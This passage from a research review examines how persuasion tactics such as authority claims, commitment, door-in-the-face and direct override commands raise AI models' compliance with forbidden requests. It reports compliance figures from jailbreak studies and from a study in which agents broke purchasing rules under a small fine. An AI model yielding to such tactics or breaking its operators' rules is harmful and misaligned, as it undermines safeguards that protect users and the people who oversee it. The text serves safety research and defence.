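Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025), in *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, combined 2.2 million conversations from ordinary users, a site where people shared their chats, and two public red-team events. They counted a conversation as an attempted jailbreak if software scored the user's messages as toxic, which happened in about 5% of cases. This method is practical for sorting millions of chats but would produce a poor sample for testing a taxonomy of persuasion, because it would miss a polite customer with a false story and might include someone who merely swore at the assistant.

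Creo and colleagues read some of the red-team and shared conversations and found that most were not jailbreak attempts. Many users were asking general-knowledge questions or trying out the system. The researchers also found that messages from the two red-team events differed more in length and compressibility than messages from most other pairs of sources, although both events drew on the same hacker community. A team therefore can't assume that one red-team exercise represents another, or that it represents the public.

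A sample from ordinary use avoids this problem but may need to be very large. If one message in 200 contains an attempt to get round a safeguard, a team has to screen about 100,000 messages to find 500 attempts. The team could sample mostly conversations that contain a refusal, as long as it also samples some that don't and weights the two groups by their true sizes.

#### Simulated users

Two studies from 2026 compared simulated users with real people. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) tested 24 simulators against 5,000 real conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They had a language model describe how each user behaved, then grouped similar descriptions and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each group. On a measure where 0 means identical distributions, the best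 simulator differed from real users by .246 for coding, while two sets of real users differed from each other by .028.

Mehri and colleagues distinguish two simulator faults that affect a coverage test in opposite ways. If simulators fail to do things that real users do, the test overstates coverage because the difficult cases never appear. If they do things that real users rarely do, the test understates coverage, and the team may add unnecessary categories. Combining simulators that behave differently brought the mix closer to real behaviour but did not fully match it.

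Zhou, Sun and colleagues studied a setting closer to the refund dispute in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026). They had 451 people play customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks, and compared them with 31 user simulators. The simulators were too cooperative and too similar to each other. They tended to give all their information at once, and when the assistant made a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas people would push back. A sample from such simulators would therefore leave out much of what people do after a refusal. The people were paid to play a part, so real customers might push back even harder.

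In TACT-Bench, Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave each simulated attacker a "tactic ladder" to follow when the assistant resists. This makes the attackers persistent, but a taxonomy that covers their messages mainly covers tactics the benchmark's designers thought of. The benchmark's 2,852 tasks also all derive from 40 handwritten ones, of which 17 are attacks. If nothing in the attack tasks fell outside the taxonomy, that would be evidence about only 17 situations, and the rule of three is no help with those.

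### What privacy rules let researchers see

The best evidence about ordinary use is in company logs, which outsiders can rarely read and company researchers often can't read either. For *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google's researchers studied requests to an image generator without seeing any of the conversations. Software grouped the conversations and released summaries of the groups, using differential privacy, a mathematical method that limits how much the results can reveal about any one person. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the researchers analysed files that contained only the output of automatic classifiers and other measurements, and they reported only figures that combined data from more than 200 users.

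These precautions work well for common behaviour but conflict with a coverage test, which depends on rare cases. Classifiers can count only tactics that someone has already defined, and summaries of large groups leave out the occasional message that fits no category. *CanaryBench* (2026), which tests whether such summaries leak private details, recommends a minimum group size and set it at 25 conversations in its experiments. Under that rule, a tactic that appears only once would never be reported, although the Good-Turing estimate is calculated from the number of such tactics.

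Publishing the logs instead isn't safe, even with names removed. *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) analyzes complete ChatGPT histories donated by 1,057 people. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information. After the researchers removed messages in which users identified themselves, a language model could still infer most users' country and gender from the rest.

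As a compromise, authorised raters could read the messages on the company's own systems and release only totals: how many attempts they read, how many fitted no category, and how many tactics appeared once. They could report that there were 12 one-off messages without releasing the text. Outsiders would have to trust the raters, or an auditor could check a sample. Users could also donate their chat histories, which would keep each person's separate chats together. But people willing to donate may be less likely to have tried anything they would rather keep private.

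### Other languages, longer conversations and tools

A taxonomy can have high overall coverage and still work badly for a particular group of users. Shelby and colleagues' test included 20 languages besides English, but these made up only 44% of the data, an average of six or seven conversations per language. Even if the taxonomy fitted every sampled conversation in one of those languages, more than a third of all conversations in that language might still contain something it doesn't cover. They also used machine translation, which may lose the level of politeness or the tone of a plea. Other studies avoid the problem by leaving those users out. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how requests develop over a conversation, kept only conversations in which every user turn was marked as English.

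Long conversations need their own sample too. The median conversation in Shelby and colleagues' test had two user turns, so at least half were too short to show tactics that develop over several refusals. A team could draw equal numbers of short and long conversations, report coverage for each, and weight the results to estimate overall coverage.

Assistants that use tools create further gaps. A user can only talk a chatbot into saying something, but a shop's assistant can also change an account, and the user can refer to that change later. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the whole interaction as one unit, including the assistant's actions and the changes they make to its records. Its simulated interactions last 14.7 turns on average. It describes each of 22 kinds of attack by six properties, including where the influence comes from and how it develops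 over time. Some of the influence comes from files that the assistant reads, which involves no compliance-gaining by the user. A taxonomy of tactics should exclude such cases from its population instead of counting them as misfits.

Hashemi Rad and colleagues test another pattern that turn-by-turn labels would miss. The simulated customer first gets the assistant to complete a permitted task, then makes a forbidden request unrelated to that task, so the sequence isn't foot-in-the-door. A rater who read the whole conversation might still find no category for it.

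### Retesting and keeping versions

A coverage result goes out of date because users learn which approaches the assistant ignores, developers release new models, and a shop may give its assistant new powers. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) labelled newer jailbreaks with an earlier scheme and had to add categories.

Creo and colleagues give some evidence that users' messages are stable over time. In the one large collection with dates, the toxicity and complexity of these messages hardly changed, while the assistant's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because of updates to the model. But the complexity measures include features such as vocabulary and readability, which could stay the same when a user replaces flattery with a false claim of approval. Users could therefore change their tactics completely without affecting these results.

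A team can detect such changes by labelling a fresh random sample at regular intervals, and whenever the model, its tools or the policy changes. Suppose raters find five misfits among 500 attempts in spring and 15 among 500 in autumn. If nothing had changed, a difference at least that large would occur about 4% of the time. The team should read the 15 before adding any categories, since a new kind of customer or a less careful rater could also explain the rise. If it uses those messages to revise the taxonomy, it needs another sample to test the revision.

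Researchers should record which version of the codebook produced each set of labels. Otherwise, splitting "authority" into claims of rank and claims of expertise could look like a sudden fall in authority claims. Keeping "authority" as a parent category would let researchers compare new counts with old ones. When the old categories can't be recovered so easily, raters can label the same messages with both versions to show how much of a trend comes from the new definitions.

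The taxonomy and the benchmark built on it also need separate version numbers. Maple and colleagues introduced their taxonomy in version 0.7, which was not a benchmark release, and left it unchanged in version 1.0 while revising other parts of the test. They plan to add more attacks in version 1.1. If they also revised the categories then, readers would need to know whether a change in a category's score came from the systems, the attacks or the definitions.

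### What to publish

Outsiders can check coverage only if they can see the categories and try them on other messages. But publishing examples of successful attempts may help people misuse a system, and developers could train their models to refuse those particular examples without making the models more resistant in general. Some benchmark designers accept these risks. JailbreakBench, for example, requires researchers who submit attacks to make them public so that others can reproduce the results.

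Maple and colleagues publish the taxonomy, the scoring rules and the measured error rates, but withhold the exact prompts, the templates and the code. Authorised auditors can see the withheld material under controlled conditions, and one member organisation has already reviewed the attacks. Because nobody can take back a published result, they judged each publication decision by the worst realistic harm. They also withheld each system's results by category, partly because they could not yet give proper margins of error.

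The definitions in a persuasion taxonomy carry little risk themselves, because most people already know how to plead, flatter or claim to be in a hurry. Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were generally no more complex than ordinary conversation, and warned that researchers could change this by publishing more sophisticated attacks. That is a reason for caution about publishing tested wording or which tactics work on which system, but a much weaker reason to withhold definitions of familiar tactics such as flattery.

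Withholding every example would make the codebook harder to apply, but invented examples about refunds or homework can illustrate most categories without helping anyone do serious harm. The residual category is the hardest to decide about because it contains the newest tactics, which other researchers most need to see and developers have had the least time to prepare for. A team could publish the size of this category immediately, give auditors the messages in it, and release general definitions of any new tactics after developers have had time to respond.

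## Testing what the categories predict

Two raters could agree perfectly on whether each message contains an even number of words, but the labels would be useless to a safety team because they are unrelated to how an AI system replies or what the user wants. Dillard found a similar problem in 1988 when he compared checklist scores with behaviour.

A tactic might help predict whether a system will comply without helping predict whether the user means harm, or the reverse. Suppose a shop's AI assistant often gives in to customers who say they are upset, and nearly all of them are honest. Saying they are upset would then predict compliance but not harmful intent. If the assistant also rejects every invented staff number, and honest customers never type one, an invented number would be a sign of harmful intent even though it never works. Experiments can show which tactics predict compliance,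 which is what a developer needs to know to make a model more resistant. A team looking for bad actors needs to know which tactics predict harmful intent, and only real conversations can show that.

### Forty-one tactics in donation requests

In *How Much Does Persuasion Strategy Matter?*, Petrova, Sokol and State (2026) tested whether tactics predict compliance among people. They used 1,017 online conversations in which one paid participant tried to persuade another to give part of their earnings to the charity Save the Children. The other person donated in 545 of them (53.6%).

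The researchers started from Marwell and Schmitt's list and Cialdini's principles, merged entries that were hard to tell apart, and ended up with 41 tactics under 11 strategies. Three language models (Qwen3, Mistral Small 3.2 and Phi-4) labelled all 10,600 of the persuaders' turns. Each turn got one label, either a tactic or one of nine labels for ordinary talk such as greetings. The models agreed only moderately, and all three gave the same detailed label to 34.1% of turns. An expert accepted 84 of 100 labels, but saw each label before judging it, which makes agreement more likely.

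None of the 11 strategies had a significant association with donating once the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They also used nine of the strategies together to predict donations. The result had a pseudo R² of .015 with Qwen's labels, and .011 and .016 with those of the other two models. Pseudo R² measures how much the predictors improve a forecast:

pseudo R² = 1 − ln L(with predictors) / ln L(without predictors)

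Here ln L is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities the forecast gave to the actual outcomes. A pseudo R² of 0 means no improvement over a forecast based only on the overall donation rate, and 1 means a perfect forecast. The overall rate alone gives the actual outcomes a typical probability of 50.1%, and a pseudo R² of .015 raises that to 50.6%. In a sample of this size, nine useless predictors would produce a pseudo R² of about .006 on average, because they would fit some patterns by chance. Adding the other person's mood and interest during the conversation raised the pseudo R² to .082 and the typical probability to 53%.

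This is good evidence that a list of the strategies someone used in a conversation barely helps to predict the outcome, but weaker evidence that tactics make no difference. The average conversation contained 4.4 tactics, and 72% of conversations contained some appeal to norms, morality or values, so a yes-or-no label for the whole conversation is crude. Errors in the labels would also hide real associations. Threats, pressure, urgency and scarcity together made up only 0.2% of turns, so the study could hardly test them.

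#### Guilt and its causes

Of the 22 tactics that appeared in at least 20 conversations, only guilt was significantly associated with fewer donations. By Qwen's labels, 32.7% of the 104 conversations with guilt ended in a donation, compared with 56.0% of the others. The gap was also about 23 or 24 percentage points with the other two models' labels. Reciprocity was associated with more donations (72.2% compared with 52.2%), but this was significant with only two of the three sets of labels.

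The three results for guilt are less independent than they seem, because the models labelled the same conversations with the same outcomes. Mistral labelled 35 conversations as containing guilt and Phi-4 labelled 36, but all three models gave only 16 conversations that label. Six of those 16 (37.5%) ended in a donation, with a 95% confidence interval from about 18% to 61%. That interval includes the 56.0% donation rate for conversations without guilt. The conversations that most clearly contained guilt are therefore too few to show that guilt goes with fewer donations.

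Persuaders may try guilt because the other person is already reluctant, so even a reliable association between guilt and fewer donations would not show that guilt puts people off. When guilt first appeared early in the conversation, 45.9% of people donated, compared with 34.3% when it first appeared in the middle and 15.6% when it first appeared late. Only the late figure differed significantly from conversations without guilt, and someone who turns to guilt near the end has probably had a discouraging conversation. Petrova and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Guilt still predicted fewer donations after they controlled for the other person's mood and interest, but they averaged both over the whole conversation, including replies that came after the guilt, so the averages don't measure how willing the person was beforehand. Reciprocity has the opposite problem, since a persuader may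 offer to match a donation only after the other person has agreed to make one.

In chat logs, a tactic can be correlated with an outcome it didn't cause. Customers seldom threaten an assistant that has just granted their refund, so threats will be more common in conversations where the assistant refuses, even if they have no effect on it. To find out what a tactic does, researchers have to decide at random which conversations contain it.

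### Seven principles and seven pairs of prompts

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) tested whether Cialdini's seven principles of influence make models more likely to comply. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for help making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote a prompt that used it and a control prompt of similar length, tone and context that didn't. They ran every combination of principle, model, substance and prompt type 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations. The models complied at least partly in 35.3% of the control conversations and 51.3% of those that used a principle.

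Some of the same researchers had tried the principles on an older model, GPT-4o mini. *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) reports separate compliance rates for a harmless request to insult the user.

| Principle | 2025, insults: control | 2025, insults: with principle | 2026, substances: control | 2026, substances: with principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | 32% | 72% | 25% | 35% |
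| Commitment | 19% | 100% | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | 28% | 50% | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | 12% | 23% | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | 13% | 85% | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | 90% | 96% | 57% | 76% |
| Unity (shared identity) | 2% | 47% | 23% | 45% |

In the 2026 study, compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and significantly in 19. The researchers chose substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with, so the rates apply only to similar requests. For those requests, the consistent increase is strong evidence that the seven prompts made the models more compliant than their controls did.

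Compliance with the control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, even though they all made the same requests of the same models without using any principle. That 38-point gap is larger than the effect of any principle. Judging by the published example, the control for commitment was the bare request, and the models complied with it 47% of the time. Against that baseline, the prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity would all seem to make the models less compliant, some slightly and others considerably.

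Comparing a message with a matched control shows what the social cue adds when the surrounding story stays the same, while comparing it with the bare request shows whether a user would do better by leaving out the whole story. A safety team needs both results to know which messages are dangerous.

The table is also not a sound basis for ranking the principles, as Meincke and colleagues warn. Scarcity raised compliance by 72 points in 2025 and 9 in 2026, while social proof went from the smallest increase to the third largest. The model, the request and the wording had all changed, so any of them could be responsible. Averages also hide variation within a single study. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, the unity prompt raised compliance from 6% to 66% for one model and one substance, an increase nearly three times its average effect.

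### Four hundred phrases and harmless instructions

Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Pragmatic Influence in LLM Instructions*, used only harmless requests. They gave five models 50 pairs of contradictory instructions, such as to describe a museum's evening events only as educational and to describe them only as entertaining. They put a short phrase with a social cue before the second instruction and recorded which instruction the model followed. Each pair appeared in both orders. Without the phrase, the models tried to follow both instructions in 75% to 97% of cases, so there was plenty of room for a cue to change the result.

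The test used 400 phrases, about 30 for each of 13 tactics, averaging eight words. The control was nonsense text of similar length in the same place. Compared with the control, the phrases made models follow only the second instruction between 43% and 233% more often. The nonsense was not entirely neutral, though. The Qwen models sometimes used it as a heading, and followed only the second instruction in 42.1% of control cases.

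The tactics ranked in much the same order across the five models, with a coefficient of concordance of .84, where 1 means identical rankings. Reciprocity, claims of status and direct commands to override other instructions ranked highest, while social proof and hypotheticals ranked lowest. However, phrases for the same tactic varied widely in their effect.

These rankings conflict with the 2026 results for Cialdini's principles, in which reciprocity had one of the two smallest effects and social proof the third largest. This may partly be because choosing between harmless instructions is different from breaking a rule. "Reciprocity" also means different things on different lists, and Geng and colleagues matched their reciprocity category to entries as varied as door-in-the-face and false promises.

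### A tactic that works in both directions

In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) tested the tactic of following a refused large request with a smaller one. The study used nine models and 60 questions that asked for a negative opinion about some type of institution. Each model got each question in four ways: directly, after refusing a more extreme version of it, after answering a harmless question on the same topic, and after refusing an extreme request on another topic. Each combination ran ten times. The table shows compliance for five of the models in three of these conditions.

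| Model | Asked directly | After a harmless question | After refusing a larger request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3% | 10.8% | 65.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.8% | 41.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 46.0% | 11.5% | 51.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7% | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The technique more than doubled compliance for Opus 5 and nearly eliminated it for Gemini 3.1 Pro, although the two models had responded similarly when asked directly. An average over all nine models would describe neither. Answering a harmless question first made every model less compliant, so the technique appears to increase Haiku 4.5's compliance when that condition is the baseline, even though it reduces compliance compared with asking directly.

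The effect also depended on the request. On requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks, the technique did not significantly raise compliance in any of the six models tested, and Opus 5's compliance fell by 13.3 points. Most of those requests were for something usable, such as code or instructions, rather than an opinion. Jordan had a model rewrite 265 of the refused requests to ask for an explanation of the topic instead, and the models answered 263 of these every time, so what a user asks for can evidently matter far more than the order in which they ask.

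Zeng and colleagues' list of forty techniques also includes door-in-the-face, but as a single message with no real refusal. In that form it ranked near the bottom. A reader who saw only the label couldn't tell that the two studies tested different things.

### Why one message can't stand for a tactic

In 1983 the communication researchers Sally Jackson and Scott Jacobs criticised the usual practice of testing types of message by comparing one example of each. Their criticism applies to these experiments. If a plea works better than a threat, the cause may be the type of message, or the plea may just be better written. Adding participants makes the comparison between those two messages more precise but doesn't show which explanation is right. The 1977 study of human persuaders had a similar fault, since its situations and its sentences varied together.

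They recommended using several messages for each type, treating differences between those messages as random variation in the analysis, and paying attention to how messages are sampled, as Brashers and Jackson (1999) summarise in *Changing Conceptions of "Message Effects"*. Brashers and Jackson then checked 24 years of articles in one leading journal and found that researchers had become less likely to rely on a single message but still rarely treated messages as random.

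Testing a tactic with only one message can make the estimate of its average compliance rate much less precise. Suppose that the effects of different messages for the same tactic have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. If a team runs 600 conversations with one message, the estimate has a standard error of about 15 points, nearly all of it from the choice of message. If the team splits the 600 conversations evenly among 30 messages, the standard error falls to about 3.4 points. With one message, the standard error would stay at about 15 points even after a million conversations.

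Another communication researcher, Morley, defended single-message studies by arguing that reviewers could combine them later. *The Search for Reliable Generalizations About Messages* (1988) replied that using many messages in one study is more dependable and efficient. This argument is even stronger for AI systems, because an extra message costs very little to test, and researchers who wait years for enough single-message studies will be combining results from models that nobody uses any more.

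Research on human persuasion indicates how much the effects of messages vary. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, combined 1,149 studies of 30 message design choices, such as whether to tell a story or to stress gains rather than losses. The median correlation between such a choice and persuasiveness was about .10. They also calculated prediction intervals, which estimate the range of effects to expect in a new study, rather than the average effect. For 93% of the choices, the interval included both positive and negative effects. Knowing that one type of message works better on average was therefore a poor guide to which of two particular messages would do better.

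### A design that separates tactics from wording

A better experiment would start with perhaps 30 messages for each tactic, written by several people who haven't seen each other's work. Argyle et al. (2025) suggest using language models to produce variations in a consistent tone, style and format. This is inexpensive, but it may leave the same model's writing patterns in every message. Raters who don't know which tactic each message is meant to represent should label the messages, and the team should drop any whose tactic the raters can't identify.

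Each message that uses a tactic needs a control of the same length that tells the same story without the tactic. Ordinary sentences are safer filler than nonsense, which a model may treat as an instruction or a puzzle. The team should also test the request on its own. The requests can be ones that a shop's policy forbids, so nobody has to write anything dangerous.

A mixed model, which is a statistical model that estimates average effects and random variation together, can then analyse the results:

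ln(P / (1 − P)) = a + T + M + R + S + TR + TS

P is the probability that the system complies, and the left side is its log-odds, which can take any value. The other terms are:

- a is the average for the controls.
- T is the average effect of the tactic.
- M is how far this message differs from the average message for its tactic.
- R is how readily systems grant this request.
- S is how compliant this AI model is in general.
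- TR and TS are the changes in the tactic's effect from one request or AI model to another.

Suppose a is −1, so the system grants 27% of the control requests. A tactic with an effect of 0.5 raises that to 38%. If one message for the tactic is unusually strong (M = 1), compliance is 62%, and if another is unusually weak (M = −1), it is 18%. A researcher who tested only the weak message would conclude that the tactic reduces compliance.

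The analysis should treat M and R as random, because the messages and requests are samples from all those the team could have used. The uncertainty about T will then include the risk of having picked unusual messages or requests. Conclusions about AI models in general would need a sample of models too, and five versions from one company are a poor substitute for five models from different companies. With only three or four models, it is better to report the results for each separately.

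With this design, testing eight tactics on five AI models would take 48,000 conversations, using 30 messages per tactic, a control for every message and 20 requests. That is fewer than half as many conversations as in the 2026 study of seven principles.

A significant value of T would not prove that the categories are useful for prediction. To test that, the team should set aside some messages, requests and AI models, then forecast compliance for them with and without the tactic labels. If the labels improve the forecasts for new messages but not for new AI models, they are useful only for systems the team has already tested.

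### Whether human categories fit language models

The case for borrowing categories from research on people rests partly on how developers train language models. The models learn from human text, in which people often defer to experts and return favours, and developers then train them further on human judgements of good replies. *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026) quotes two of the researchers behind the 2026 study, who say that a model is more likely to comply if told that a survey of people favours complying, while a survey of AIs makes no difference. One would expect this of a model that had learned from human examples. In Jordan's experiments, too, all nine models complied more after refusing a larger version of the same request than after refusing an unrelated one. The original door-in-the-face experiments found that people also respond to the requester's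 concession.

However, the overall effect Jordan found changed direction from one model to another and depended on whether the request was for usable content, which has no counterpart in the human research. The lists drawn from human research also omit some effective tactics. Geng and colleagues had to add a category for direct override commands, which were among the strongest tactics they tested.

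Human categories may also be too broad for models. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) kept the trivia question and wrong answer the same and changed only the description of the answer's source. In every open-weight model it tested (those whose files anyone can download), a tentative source changed the fewest answers and a supposedly verified one changed the most. A single "authority" category would hide this difference.

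Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, found that models differ in the kind of pressure that affects them. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant under a rule that required them to choose suppliers costing nearly twice as much. Across a range of conditions, they followed the rule between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell from 100% to 34% when it was told about a small fine that was unlikely to be enforced, while five other models stayed at 100%. Economists have seen the same effect as Gemini's in people. When a day-care centre introduced a fine for late pickups, parents came late more often.

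O'Keefe and Hoeken found inconsistent effects in people too, so inconsistent effects in models don't by themselves show that human categories are wrong for them. A taxonomy of tactics also describes what users do, and users are people, so "plea" can be a good label for a customer's message whether or not the assistant responds to pleas as a person would. It seems reasonable to keep the human categories for labelling conversations, add the tactics that only make sense with machines, and assume nothing about how well any tactic works until someone has tested it on the system in question.

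Such results may not last long. The average increase from using a principle was about 39 points on GPT-4o mini and 16 on the three newer models, but the requests also changed, so newer training may not explain the whole difference. In Jordan's study, the increase fell from 25.8 points for Opus 4.5 to 13.7 for Opus 4.8, then rose to 36.5 for Opus 5. Eight of the nine models were also services that their developers could change without notice.

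How obvious a tactic is may also matter. Two of the researchers told Dolan that newer models comply far less often when they detect a persuasion tactic. If so, two messages with the same label could have opposite effects if one is obvious and the other subtle. Detection probably doesn't explain Jordan's reversals, because none of the 5,400 replies to the technique mentioned a persuasion tactic, though a model might detect one without mentioning it.

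### From a tactic to a user's intentions

Predicting harm is a different problem because it depends on how many users mean harm. Suppose 1% of a shop's 10,000 conversations are adversarial, and users claim authority in 40% of those and 3% of the rest.

| | Authority claim | No authority claim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Ordinary | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 337 | 9,663 | 10,000 |

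If the shop flags every authority claim, it will flag 337 conversations, of which only 40 will be adversarial. The tactic is more than 13 times as common among adversarial users, so its presence raises the chance that a conversation is adversarial from 1% to about 12%. But nearly nine in ten of the flagged users will be ordinary customers, and the shop will miss 60 of the 100 adversarial conversations.

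The result depends heavily on the share of users who are adversarial. If it were 10%, about 60% of flagged conversations would be adversarial, but at 0.1%, only about 1% would be. A detector tested on a dataset that is half attacks will therefore look much better than it does when used in a shop.

The calculation also assumes perfect labels. If an LLM annotator wrongly finds an authority claim in 2% of the conversations without one, the adversarial share of flagged conversations drops from 12% to about 8%.

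Combining tactics can help identify adversarial users, but it helps less if ordinary users also tend to combine them. Suppose 30% of adversarial users and 2% of ordinary users claim prior approval. If claims of authority and prior approval were independent within each group, about 67% of the conversations containing both would be adversarial. But managers who truthfully claim authority may often have prior approval too. If 20% of the ordinary users who claim authority also claim prior approval, the figure falls to about 17%. Either way, the shop would catch only 12 of the 100 adversarial users by looking for both claims.

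To measure these rates, a team has to identify adversarial users without relying on the tactic, or the result will be circular. A shop could check whether the claimed position or approval was real. It should also distinguish harmful intent from asking for something the policy forbids, because many honest customers don't know the policy.

Whether a flag that is right 12% of the time is useful depends on what the shop does with it. Checking all 337 claims against a staff list takes little effort and inconveniences almost nobody, but refusing all 337 requests would turn away 297 ordinary customers to stop 40 adversarial ones.
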